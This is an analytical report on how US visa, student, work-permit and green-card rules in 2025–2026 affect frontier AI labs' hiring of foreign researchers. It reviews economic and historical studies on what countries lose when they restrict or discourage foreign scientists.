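After a US university admits a Chinese graduate student, a State Department officer at a consulate in China interviews her for an F-1, the ordinary student visa. The officer must apply Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020. It bars Chinese nationals from coming for graduate study or research on a student or exchange visa if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research for military purposes. The State Department has not published a list of these institutions, so applicants may learn only at the consulate that their old university is one of them. An officer would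 probably refuse a graduate of Beihang University, an aerospace school in Beijing with close military ties.

The proclamation does little to protect frontier labs because it doesn't cover H-1B or O-1 visas. OpenAI could still hire a Beihang graduate whom the proclamation had kept out of an American university, if he passed the usual visa checks.

The State Department can revoke a visa after issuing it. Someone who loses a visa while in the United States can often stay but can't return after a trip home. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Within weeks, President Trump said Chinese students were welcome. Officials have also announced "continuous vetting" of all 55 million visa holders, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump's immigration crackdown is keeping foreign professionals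 out*.

Lin Mei will also need permission to finish her degree. The government used to admit students for as long as their studies lasted, and university officials extended their stay when necessary. A rule that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published in July 2026 gives each student a fixed end date instead. Kraus notes that the draft rule set a four-year limit, and doctorates usually take longer. Students who need more time must pay to apply to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of DHS, or leave and seek a new visa abroad. Neither option is certain to succeed, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). DHS says the old system let thousands of people enrol in one course after another to avoid leaving.

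The same rule stops graduate students from changing programmes once they have started (Forum Together, *Duration of Status Rule Explainer*, 2026). A student who arrives to study statistics and decides in her second year to build language models may have to do that work within the statistics department.

### Working on a student visa

Doctoral students often spend a summer at a company, and labs recruit from their interns. Foreign students usually do this through Curricular Practical Training (CPT), which their university authorises. In August 2026 the government told universities to authorise CPT only if every student on the programme must do such training to graduate, which few doctorates in computer science require. Harvard and MIT have paused some authorisations, according to Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026). *DHS signals heightened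 scrutiny of CPT programs* (2026), advice to universities from the law firm Nixon Peabody, warns that the government is stressing personal consequences for university officials who approve training improperly. Officials who are unsure whether they can approve a request therefore have a strong reason to refuse it.

After her doctorate, Lin Mei can work for a year under OPT, and for two more because her degree is in a technical field. The university recommends her and USCIS issues the work permit. Under the new student rule, many graduates will also need USCIS to extend their stay. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, expects some to start work late or have to stop partway (*New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment*, 2026).

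The fee that DHS proposed in October 2026 is a bigger threat to OPT. Universities would pay $70,000 the first time they recommended a student and $30,000 for each later recommendation (O'Brien 2026, *Closing America's Front Door*). Lin Mei's university would pay $100,000 for her to work for three years, although her employer would get most of the benefit. A frontier lab could presumably repay the university, but most employers of new graduates would not, and many universities would stop recommending students.

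O'Brien, who works on immigration at IFP, thinks the fees would "essentially destroy" OPT. IFP campaigns for more skilled immigration, but the prediction is plausible. More graduates enter the American workforce through OPT than through any work visa, and people on OPT account for most H-1B applications.

### The H-1B lottery

An H-1B takes several months even when everything goes well. The employer registers Lin Mei in March. If USCIS selects her registration, the employer gets the Labor Department to certify the pay and working conditions, then petitions USCIS. She can start in October. She needs a visa from a consulate before she comes or, if she is already in the United States, when she next travels abroad. The State Department now tells visa applicants to make their social-media profiles public.

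Congress allows 65,000 H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) reports that USCIS received 211,600 eligible registrations for visas beginning in October 2026, down from 343,981 a year earlier. That is about two visas for every five registrations, compared with one for every four before. At those odds, three tries in a plain lottery during OPT would give Lin Mei about a 79% chance of winning at least once, compared with 57% at the earlier odds. Her real chances would be somewhat better, because USCIS selects extra registrations to allow for employers who drop out.

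A December 2025 DHS rule now gives each worker one to four entries in the lottery, depending on how the offered salary compares with local pay for the same occupation. Kraus objects that a well-paid event planner could have better odds than a young AI engineer who earns more. IFP estimated that the draft rule would raise the median salary of successful applicants by only 3%.

This is less of a problem for frontier labs than for other AI employers. America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a compilation of Labor Department records, gives a median salary of $280,000 for OpenAI's 2026 filings. That probably puts many of its recruits in the upper pay levels, even for San Francisco. A start-up that pays partly in shares will do worse, because shares usually don't count towards the official wage.

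### Two fees of about $100,000

Trump's September 2025 proclamation required employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker abroad. It exempted people already in the country, including students. Lin Mei's employer would therefore not have owed the payment, but an American lab hiring a researcher in Paris would have.

Employers reacted strongly. Consulates received 91% fewer H-1B petitions between September 2025 and May 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, according to official statistics that Forum Together cites, but employers still used the whole annual allowance. They seem to have hired people already in the United States instead of people abroad, although some may just have been waiting for the courts to rule.

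Judges disagreed about whether the payment was legal. In December 2025, a federal court in Washington, D.C., upheld it under the president's power to restrict the entry of foreigners. In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston ruled for 20 states that had sued, finding that the payment was a tax Congress had not authorized the president to impose. An appeals court refused to suspend Sorokin's order. Trump extended the proclamation to September 2027 anyway, but *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the order was still preventing the government from collecting the money in late October.

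DHS has proposed a fee of $103,265 on a different legal basis, its power to recover the cost of immigration services. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, DHS calculated the fee by dividing about $8.78 billion in costs from six agencies by the 85,000 capped visas. Previous fees covered little beyond USCIS's own costs, so a court will probably have to decide whether DHS can charge H-1B employers for the rest of the immigration system.

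The new fee would affect far more AI researchers than the first because it would apply to people already in the country. These include graduates of American universities, who EIG found make up most new H-1B holders in AI. Lin Mei's employer would have to pay it for her. If the courts upheld the first fee, an employer recruiting from abroad would owe both, more than $200,000 in total.

### The O-1

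The O-1 has no cap, lottery or six-figure fee. An employer can petition USCIS at any time of year and, for an extra fee, get a first answer within about three weeks. Scientists who haven't won a major international prize must normally meet three of eight tests. The tests include important original work, scholarly articles, judging other people's work and a high salary, so a generous offer from a lab helps the researcher qualify. The visa lasts up to three years, and USCIS can renew it.

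In 2022 the Biden administration issued guidance that made it easier for scientists to show they qualified. Lawyers quoted in the Daily Herald say officials have become stricter under Trump about both the O-1 and the EB-1, the green card for people of extraordinary ability. They describe refusals of top engineers, including one who worked on AI at Capital One. When the article appeared in late 2025, the latest official figures ran only to June and showed no notable rise in work visa refusals. The lawyers may have noticed a real change before it appeared in the statistics, but successful applications are less likely to attract attention.

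### The green card

Before sponsoring a green card, most employers must go through PERM, the Labor Department's process for checking whether qualified US workers are available. It includes advertising the job and often takes more than a year. The employer then petitions USCIS, and the worker waits for a green card to become available. Researchers can skip PERM if they qualify for the EB-1 or persuade USCIS that their work serves the national interest.

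For Indian and Chinese researchers, the longest stage is often the wait for a green card. The law makes about 140,000 employment-based green cards available each year and ordinarily limits each country to 7%, or about 9,800. Workers' spouses and children count toward both limits. In late 2025, in EB-2, the main category for people with advanced degrees, the government was issuing green cards to Indians whose cases dated from 2013 and Chinese whose cases dated from 2021. The EB-1 wait was shorter, at roughly three to four years for both groups.

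Unlike the deemed-export rule, these limits depend on where a person was born. If Lin Mei had become a Canadian citizen before joining the lab, the deemed-export rule would treat her as Canadian when a colleague showed her source code, but she would still wait in the Chinese queue for a green card. On her actual path, she would finish her doctorate in about 2032, use OPT until 2035 and perhaps get a green card around 2040.

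Losing her job during the wait could force her to leave. H-1B workers now have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, and DHS wants to end this grace period.

The last step is a green card, and more than half of new holders each year apply from inside the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Green Card Policy Shuns Decades of Legal Immigration Norms*. In May 2026, USCIS announced that people in the country temporarily would have to apply from abroad except in extraordinary circumstances. Its memo was narrower than the announcement, according to JURIST's *US immigration memo directs most green card applicants to apply from abroad* (2026). The memo tells officers to treat applications from inside the country as a favour and makes an exception for visas such as the H-1B, whose holders may openly plan to stay.

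A week later, DHS said the memo was only a reminder of officers' existing discretion, although lawyers said officers had begun asking applicants why they hadn't applied in their home countries. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues policy memorandum characterizing adjustment of status* lists an October lawsuit by professors and unions, but no ruling.

The American Immigration Council's *New USCIS Memo May Force More Green Card Applicants to Apply from Abroad* lists O-1 holders among those more at risk of having to do so. Labs can use the O-1 to avoid the H-1B's lottery and fees, but the researcher may face more trouble later when applying for a green card. USCIS has said that people whose work brings economic benefit or serves the national interest may be able to continue as before. This could cover many AI researchers, though an officer would still have to agree.

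### Which rules apply in December 2026

| Measure | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 on Chinese graduate students | In effect since June 2020, with no expiry date |
| Fixed end dates for students' stays | Final rule, with an effective date of September 15, 2026 |
| Stricter limits on internships (CPT) | Guidance in use since August 2026 |
| OPT fees of $70,000 and $30,000 | Proposal; comments closed November 9 |
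| H-1B selection weighted by wage | Final rule, in use |
| $100,000 H-1B payment | Extended to September 2027, but a court order prevents collection |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Proposal; comments closed September 24 |
| End of the 60-day grace period | Proposal |
| Closer review of O-1 and EB-1 cases | Change in practice that lawyers report, without a new rule |
| Memo on green-card applications from inside the country | In use since May 2026; lawsuit pending |

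The measures that would cost employers and universities most are still proposals or are being challenged in court. If DHS finalizes the $103,265 rule, it will apply to petitions filed in 2027, so a company preparing for the March lottery can't be sure what a successful registration will cost.

### What a rich lab can pay for

Frontier labs have applied for more H-1B workers since the first fee, while the larger companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft have applied for far fewer. Labor Department certifications for Anthropic rose from 10 in the first three months of 2025 to 59 in the same months of 2026, and OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63, according to Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026).

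The filings don't support Munis's conclusion that the AI companies were willing to pay $100,000 per worker. A certification comes before the petition and doesn't always lead to one. It can also cover a person who is changing employers or already in the country, for whom no payment was due. The two labs were growing quickly and started from very low numbers, so the increase is better evidence of their hiring than of their response to the fee.

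The proposed fee would hardly affect them either. Anthropic would pay about $6.1 million for 59 workers, which is less than two hours' revenue based on the $16.29 billion it earned in the first half of 2026. Still, TechNet, a trade association to which Anthropic belongs, has asked USCIS to withdraw the proposal.

Money helps less with green cards. A lab can hire good lawyers and support an EB-1 application, but it can't pay to move an Indian engineer up the queue. The government's Gold Card offers faster approval for $1 million, but Kraus notes that Indian and Chinese applicants might still wait for years after paying.

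A lab can also face legal trouble over PERM. In August 2026, OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle allegations that they had discouraged Americans from applying for jobs meant for visa holders. The case involved fewer than ten jobs. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers* describes advertisements on late-night radio and a requirement to apply on paper by post. HR Dive reports that the companies denied the allegations. The case gives other labs a reason to use the categories that skip PERM, but lawyers say officers have become stricter in those categories.

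### Anthropic's fear of targeted visa action

In October 2026, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share offering that its public positions on AI regulation could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". It separately warned that changes to immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep skilled staff. That second warning is common. Apple and several other companies gave investors similar ones in late 2025, and lawyers include them partly to protect a company from being sued later. The warning about targeted actions is more unusual and follows a dispute.

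Rahman recounts that in February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop limits on some military uses. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. There is no public evidence that the government has since treated visa applications for Anthropic's staff differently.

The US government would have many opportunities to use immigration decisions against a particular company. Officers have wide discretion over O-1 petitions and green-card applications, and a September 2026 order directs agencies to consider an employer's recent layoffs when they review H-1B cases. The government can also favour a company. The proclamation that created the $100,000 H-1B payment lets DHS exempt everyone who works for a particular firm, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS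 announce $100,000 H-1B fee*. If a court revived the payment, officials could waive it for one lab and collect it from a rival. An H-1B holder worried about her status might then choose the lab on better terms with the White House.

### Start-ups, universities and students

A start-up with $3 million in the bank would spend more than 3% of its money on a $103,265 fee for permission to employ one person, before paying any salary. *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee could choke off startups’ access to AI talent* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, as saying that the first fee "won't bother big tech" but would "kneecap" start-ups. Tan has an interest in the matter, but the arithmetic supports his point. A start-up can use the O-1 for a well-known scientist, but a promising engineer with few publications may not qualify. High fees would therefore tend to concentrate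 foreign researchers in the companies that already lead.

The H-1B rules favor universities, which are exempt from the cap and can hire at any time of year. AACOM's *Higher Education Exempt from DHS-Proposed $103,265 H-1B Fee* (2026) confirms that the proposed fee would not apply to them either. A postdoctoral researcher who later moves to Anthropic normally has to enter the lottery for the first time, and Anthropic would have to pay the fee. This would help universities keep people whom labs would otherwise hire. But the student rules and the proposed OPT fees would hurt universities much more than this would help them, because universities depend on foreign doctoral students, who come partly for the chance to work in the US afterwards.

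Students have the least control over this process. Lin Mei can't pay the fee that might prevent her university from recommending her, and she has no employer yet to hire a lawyer for her. In a survey cited by Kraus, 18% of foreign students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay said they would definitely not have come to the United States if their stay had been limited to a fixed period. Another 31% said they probably wouldn't have. People often say they would leave and then don't, so the true effect may be much smaller. But the survey asked only students who had already chosen the United States. An applicant with offers from both Tsinghua and Pittsburgh can still avoid the process by staying home.

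## What happens to research when a country restricts or discourages foreign scientists

Nobody can directly count the research that the United States loses, because an applicant who chooses Tsinghua over Pittsburgh appears in no American record. Economists instead study cases where a government kept scientists out, or drove them out, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their work. They compare the companies, cities or fields that lost people with similar ones that didn't.

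Most of these studies count patents, which are a poor measure of frontier labs' work because the labs keep many of their best methods secret. The studies are still useful for judging when an employer can replace the people it loses.

### When Congress changed the number of visas

Around the turn of the century, Congress raised the annual cap on H-1B visas from 65,000 to 195,000, then let it fall back in 2004. Kerr and Lincoln (2010), in *The Supply Side of Innovation*, used these changes to study American invention between 1995 and 2008. Because the cap applies to the whole country, they compared cities that relied heavily on the visa, such as San Francisco, with cities that hardly used it, such as San Antonio. If H-1B workers contribute to invention, patenting should follow the cap more closely in San Francisco than in San Antonio.

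Kerr and Lincoln studied how changes in the number of H-1B visa holders affected patenting in American cities. Patents don't record citizenship, so they guessed inventors' origins from their names. When the national number of H-1B holders grew by 10%, patenting by people with Indian and Chinese names grew by an extra 1% to 4% for each standard deviation in a city's reliance on the visa. Total patenting grew by an extra 0.3% to 0.7%. People with Anglo-Saxon names, who account for about 70% of American patents, did not patent less. Among 77 large companies, the effect on inventors with Indian and Chinese names was 4% to 5%, and it was strongest at computer companies.

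The main weakness is timing. Congress raised the cap during the dot-com boom and let it fall after the crash, and technology companies would have patented more during the boom anyway. Kerr and Lincoln checked for this and found no similar pattern in Canadian cities. Their results also held when they left out computer patents or the cities that relied most on the visa. But a later team ran the same kind of comparison on its own data for 2003 to 2008 and found gains in patenting only when it ignored companies' different existing trends.

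### How a lottery works as an experiment

Companies that hire H-1B workers grow faster and patent more than other companies, but this doesn't show that the visas are the cause, because thriving companies are more likely to look abroad for staff. The visa lottery gets around this problem by picking winners at random. When similar companies each apply for one visa, the other differences between winners and losers average out over thousands of draws, so any gap that later opens between the two groups must come from the visas.

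Companies that apply for more visas also win more, so researchers have to separate luck from demand for visas. In a lottery where half of applications succeed, a company that enters four should expect two visas. If it gets three, the extra one is due to luck. A company that enters one application and loses has half a visa fewer than expected. Researchers can then test whether the lucky companies did better than the unlucky ones.

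This method reveals little about large employers, because a company with 500 applications consistently wins close to the average share. It also measures what a visa does for one company compared with its rivals, which may differ from what it does for the country. If a losing company's candidate finds another way into the United States and joins a competitor, the country still gains the engineer that the company lost. Because the government now gives better-paid workers more entries, studies of the newer lotteries will have to compare workers with equal odds.

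### Lottery winners compared with losers

*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) examines the visas for fiscal years 2006 and 2007, when the government took applications in order of arrival and drew lots only among those that arrived on the day the cap was reached. It covers 2,750 companies and 7,243 applications, matched to tax and patent records.

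In the study, a company that won one extra visa employed about 1.5 fewer other workers than it would have otherwise, although the true figure could be one. Over roughly eight years, the extra visa made almost no difference to patents. For companies with ten or fewer employees, the data rule out a gain of more than about half a percent. There was also some evidence that pay per employee fell and profits rose, which fits the complaint that employers use the visa to save money.

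This is partly because few of the workers would have patented anything. Most applications were for "systems analysis and programming", and the pay was closer to a support technician's than a software engineer's.

Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner found a very different result for start-ups in *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (2021). They followed 1,866 young companies, mostly in technology, that had already raised outside money and had applied for visas in four years when the government allocated the whole quota by lottery. Within three years, 48.9% of the companies that won every visa they wanted had raised more money, compared with 40.6% of those that won none. Luckier companies were also more likely to go public or be sold for a good price, and one standard deviation more luck was associated with 5.8% more patents. The gain in funding was concentrated among companies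 that offered more than the going wage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the visas mainly supplied cheap labour.

The government returned losing applications unopened and kept no record of them, so Dimmock and colleagues used each company's earlier filings with the Labor Department to estimate how many visas it had sought. A start-up that filed with the Labor Department, ran into trouble and never applied for the visa would look like it had lost the lottery, which could make winning seem more valuable than it was. But they found no sign that stronger companies had higher win rates, and in 2017, when the records allowed a check, 91% of the filings their method would have counted were for new workers.

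*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports the view that companies gain. It used census records on about 20,000 companies that entered the April 2007 lottery. Each win added 0.83 workers to a company's total staff for at least five years, and companies that won all their visas were 2.5 percentage points more likely to survive than companies that lost them all. Results were similar for the 2020 lotteries, for which the researchers had the actual applications.

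| Study | Companies | Main result of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Doran and colleagues | 2,750 that applied on the day the cap was reached | About 1.5 fewer other workers per visa; almost no change in patents |
| Dimmock and colleagues | 1,866 start-ups with outside funding | More funding, more successful sales and listings, more patents |
| Mahajan and colleagues | About 20,000 in the first large lottery | 0.83 more workers in total per visa; better survival |

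### Why the lottery studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which applications each team studied. Dimmock and colleagues point out that the fiscal year 2006 lottery for regular visas awarded only about 150, with fewer than 4% of applicants winning. The next year 98% won, and lotteries this lopsided provide little information. An employer desperate for a particular engineer would also have applied well before the cap was nearly reached, so the last-day applications may have been less important.

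Doran and colleagues have a partial answer. Companies that applied on the last day had patented more in the past than earlier applicants and wanted workers with higher degrees. Three other methods, including one that used the 2007 lottery, also showed no meaningful gain in patents. But Doran and colleagues inferred that lottery's losers from Labor Department forms filed in March and April. According to Dimmock and colleagues, about a third of the relevant forms arrive in February and almost none in April.

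The effect of losing a foreign worker probably depends on the kind of employer. A large computer services company that loses an H-1B worker can hire another programmer, but a start-up with eight employees may have spent months looking for someone who understands its one product. Mahajan and colleagues found that companies with fewer than ten employees grew by one worker for each visa they won, while larger companies grew much less. Companies with high wages and high productivity also gained more than others.

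Mahajan and colleagues estimate that each visa lottery win brought a company only about 0.3 more college-educated immigrants, perhaps because losing companies hired immigrants by other routes. Most of the extra workers at winning companies had no degree. Native graduates as a group did not lose jobs, but pay fell by about 5% for young ones who had been at the company for some time. The study is favourable to the visa, but this finding gives some support to the complaint about wages.

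Frontier labs resemble the employers that gain most, since they pay far above the going rate and want specific people. But they are also large enough that losing one visa out of 59 in the lottery would matter little, unless they needed that particular person.

### Jobs that follow the worker abroad

A company that can't bring an engineer to California can employ her in Vancouver instead. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, matched visa records with confidential government data on the foreign offices of American multinationals. Her analyses of the 2004 fall in the visa cap and the 2007 and 2008 visa lotteries gave consistent results.

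For every visa that a multinational failed to get, it hired about 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. Most of the growth in hiring abroad was in China, India and Canada, and research jobs moved most. Some companies opened offices in countries where they had none before.

American multinationals prefer to keep research at home, where they still did 85% of it, measured by spending, in 2018. The visa refusals therefore pushed them to move jobs abroad that they would otherwise have kept in the United States. For companies with few foreign offices, more than half of the refusals produced no job abroad, so moving the work was an imperfect substitute. Glennon's figures count jobs, so they don't show whether the rejected engineers filled them or whether the work was as good.

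Kraus's suspicion that visa restrictions push companies to hire abroad therefore has good support. If a frontier lab moved jobs to London or Zurich, the United States would lose the researchers' taxes, their chance conversations with people at other labs and any start-ups they later founded. But export controls and the labs' own fears of theft make it hard to offer a rejected Chinese researcher comparable work in Beijing, so she would be more likely to join a Chinese lab.

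### The chemists Germany dismissed

The lottery studies deal with small changes, but in 1933 the Nazi government ordered the removal of "non-Aryans" from the civil service, including university posts, and extended the dismissals to Austria in 1938. About 2,400 academics were among the roughly 133,000 German Jewish émigrés who had fled by 1944, according to the Joint Data Center's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*.

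Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, studied émigré chemists, because chemists patent much of what they discover. They compared patenting in 166 technology classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists had worked. Some were fields of chemists who had moved to the United States, while the rest were fields only of chemists who had not. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% more in the émigrés' fields than in the others.

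To check whether the émigrés had picked fields that were already growing quickly in America, Moser and colleagues looked at what the dismissed chemists had worked on before 1933, when American prospects could not have influenced their choices. They still found the increase. It came mostly from new inventors who entered the émigrés' fields, while inventors already in those fields did not become much more productive. A scientist's arrival can therefore increase invention well beyond her own output, but the benefit takes years to appear because other people have to learn the subject.

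The true effect may have been larger than 31%. The NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* notes that some of the strongest chemists may have stayed in Europe at prestigious British universities, and that some who reached America could not find suitable work. The United States also did not make much effort to welcome the refugees. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Moser and colleagues describe refugees who struggled to get affidavits from American relatives and visas from unfriendly consuls. Antisemitism then kept some of them out of university posts.

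Germany's experience is just as relevant to a country considering a ban. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared German and Austrian science departments that lost staff to the Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but those that lost scientists still produced less decades later. Losing the most eminent scientists was especially harmful because they had attracted other good ones.

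### Quotas that exempted scientists

In 1921 and 1924, Congress set quotas to reduce immigration from Eastern and Southern Europe. It was targeting low-skilled workers and exempted scientists and students, but scientists stayed away too.

Moser and San (2019), in *Immigration, Science and Invention*, collected the birthplaces and careers of more than 80,000 American scientists. Until the 1924 immigration quotas, scientists from Eastern and Southern Europe arrived in numbers comparable to those from Northern and Western Europe, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Scientific Cost of Immigrant Quotas* (2021). Their arrivals then fell sharply. Moser and San estimate that by the 1950s the United States had 1,170 fewer of these scientists than it would have had without the quotas, and that patenting by American scientists in their fields fell by about two-thirds compared with other fields.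 The newest version, Moser, Parsa and San's *Immigration and Innovation* (2025), uses publications from around the world to identify those fields and again finds that the quotas discouraged scientists from coming to study and work.

This is the best historical evidence that an exemption may not protect the people it covers. Someone choosing where to study in 1925 may have seen that his relatives could not follow him, or concluded that people like him were unwelcome. Lawmakers who exempt AI researchers from a wider restriction today would have the same problem, especially if the exemption depended on an officer's judgement.

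The size of the effect on invention is less certain, because the quotas cut every kind of immigration. Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) found that patenting fell by 11% among inventors who lived in places that lost more immigrants, and by 15% in the counties most affected. The decline was larger at companies that depended on big factories. Fewer workers meant less reason to invent machines for mass production, so some of the decline may have come from the loss of labourers rather than scientists. A frontier lab doesn't need a large local workforce in the same way, so only the loss of scientists and their students carries over to AI.

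### The China Initiative

A government can also discourage scientists without refusing any visas. In November 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme to prosecute trade-secret theft and other economic espionage that benefited China. Prosecutors soon charged university researchers too, usually with hiding Chinese jobs or grants from the American agencies that funded their work.

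The US Justice Department never published a full list of China Initiative cases, so Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) compiled one for MIT Technology Review in *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*. They found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by 2021. That figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because many of the others were awaiting trial or were in China, where American police could not arrest them.

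The programme did catch spies, including Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years. The cases against professors were much less successful. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury failed to reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The best-known professor convicted was the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, but his convictions were for lying about his Chinese contract and for tax offences, and prosecutors never accused him of stealing anything.

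The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had seen no sign that prejudice had influenced prosecutors. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 professors of Chinese descent at American universities as the programme was ending. Some 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages could be too high for Chinese-American scientists in general. People who think about leaving also may not leave, and most of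 the Chinese researchers whom Carnegie followed from 2019 stayed in America.

### Students who went elsewhere

Surveys can't show whether fear changed anyone's work or plans. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and Xiao, 2024) comes closer by using CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others before and after US-China relations worsened.

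Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme. Those who came became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. In both cases, more went to other English-speaking countries. Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States became 2% to 6% less productive as hostility rose. Scientists in China cited American work much less than before, although their own average output did not fall.

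The pattern fits Carnegie's finding. Established researchers mostly stayed, while students, who had less to lose by going elsewhere, became harder to attract. A drop in students would take years to reduce the number of senior researchers, so a government could do considerable damage before its stay rates fell.

Flynn and colleagues can't say how much of this the China Initiative caused, because there was also a trade war in the same years, along with shorter visas for some Chinese students and hostile speeches by politicians. They also assume that Chinese and other students would otherwise have followed similar trends, but Chinese universities were improving quickly. This might explain why some students stayed at home, though it can't easily explain why others went to Britain or Canada.

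The effect could be larger now than in 2018, when an ambitious AI student had few good alternatives to the United States. KrASIA quotes a Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance, TikTok's owner: "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." A lab's own security checks might also discourage people if they wrongly flagged enough employees with Chinese names.

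### Qian Xuesen

The case people cite most often in this debate is that of Qian Xuesen, who came from China to study at MIT in 1935, moved to Caltech, and helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War and interviewed captured German rocket scientists for it.

In 1950 the US government accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied, and revoked his security clearance. Unable to do much of his work, he tried to leave for China. Officials detained him and sought to deport him, but also refused to let him go because of what he knew. He spent five years under surveillance in California. In 1955, during talks about Americans held in China, the United States allowed him to leave. He became the leading figure in China's missile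 programme and worked on its first satellite, which flew in 1970. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

The US government's decision to deport Qian Xuesen was certainly a bad one on the evidence it had. In her 1995 biography of him, *Thread of the Silkworm*, Iris Chang found no proof that he had been a spy or a Communist Party member. The decision's effect on history is harder to judge. China would have built rockets without him, since the Soviet Union gave it missiles and sent engineers until 1960. But when those engineers left, China had someone who had seen how to organise a large rocket project and could train others.

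The five-year delay was meant to make his knowledge out of date. It probably did so for the details of American rockets, but he kept his judgement about which problems to attack and in what order. A lab that dismissed its Chinese researchers after a ban would face the same problem. Its secrets might lose their value within a year or two, but the researchers would still be good at the work.

### When a few hundred people matter

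Estimates for a typical employer can miss most of the value of foreign engineers if that value comes from a few people. Suppose a country admits 1,000 engineers. For 995 of them, the employer could have found someone just as good. The other five each bring an idea worth $1 billion. The average visa is then worth $5 million, yet the typical employer gains nothing. Doran and colleagues used medians for their main estimates of employment and a compressed scale for patents, to limit the influence of a few extreme companies. These methods are sensible for studying a typical employer, but they would make the five engineers' contribution hard to detect. In the start-up study, fewer than 1% of companies produced half of the patents.

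O'Brien cites an estimate that immigrants accounted for a third of American innovation between 1990 and 2016, mostly by making their native-born colleagues more productive. Researchers in a frontier lab work closely together on a few models, so a good idea can spread through the whole company within days.

The early history of weather forecasting by computer shows how much one scientist can advance a country's research. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a leading Swedish-American meteorologist, returned to Stockholm after the war and invited foreign colleagues to join him. In 1954 Sweden became the first country to make computer forecasts in real time, ahead of the United States. Rossby's success also depended on access to one of the world's fastest computers, which Sweden had built after Washington signalled that it would restrict exports. Researchers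 in Tokyo also did impressive work, but Japan's weather agency had no computer of its own until 1959, and nearly a dozen of the group's students moved to the United States.

Stories about individual scientists are easy to overuse, because people remember the ones who turned out to matter and not the many whom a country refused without any visible loss. Neufeld gives the example of Katalin Karikó, whose work led to mRNA vaccines. She came to the United States in 1985, before Congress tightened the rules, and later joined the German company BioNTech, which developed one of the main vaccines. No visa officer in 1985 could have known how important she would be, so a policy that tries to admit only future stars will miss some of them.

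The number of people affected at once may matter most. When a lab loses one researcher in a lottery, her colleagues can cover for her while it looks for someone else. If a ban removed several hundred people from the few American labs that train frontier models, those labs would all be hiring at the same time from a much smaller pool. The German departments after 1933 would then be a better guide to the damage than the lottery results. German universities had decades to rebuild, but frontier models become outdated within months, so Chinese labs could overtake an American lab that needed even two years to recover.

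## What other countries' recruitment and exit policies have achieved

Other governments spend money to attract researchers whom the United States refuses or frightens away. China has tried hardest, and it has recently begun to restrict who may leave. Britain, Canada, the European Union and the Gulf states rely on visas, grants and, in the Gulf, high pay.

### What a talent programme pays for

A typical programme gives the scientist a signing bonus or a higher salary, and often helps her buy a home. Her university gets a grant to equip a laboratory and hire assistants, and the government may simplify visas for her family. For someone in her thirties, the laboratory grant can matter more than the bonus, because it lets her run her own group. RIETI's *China in Transition*, from a Japanese government research institute, adds that Chinese officials appeal to returnees' cultural identity and offer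 them status and a part in national development.

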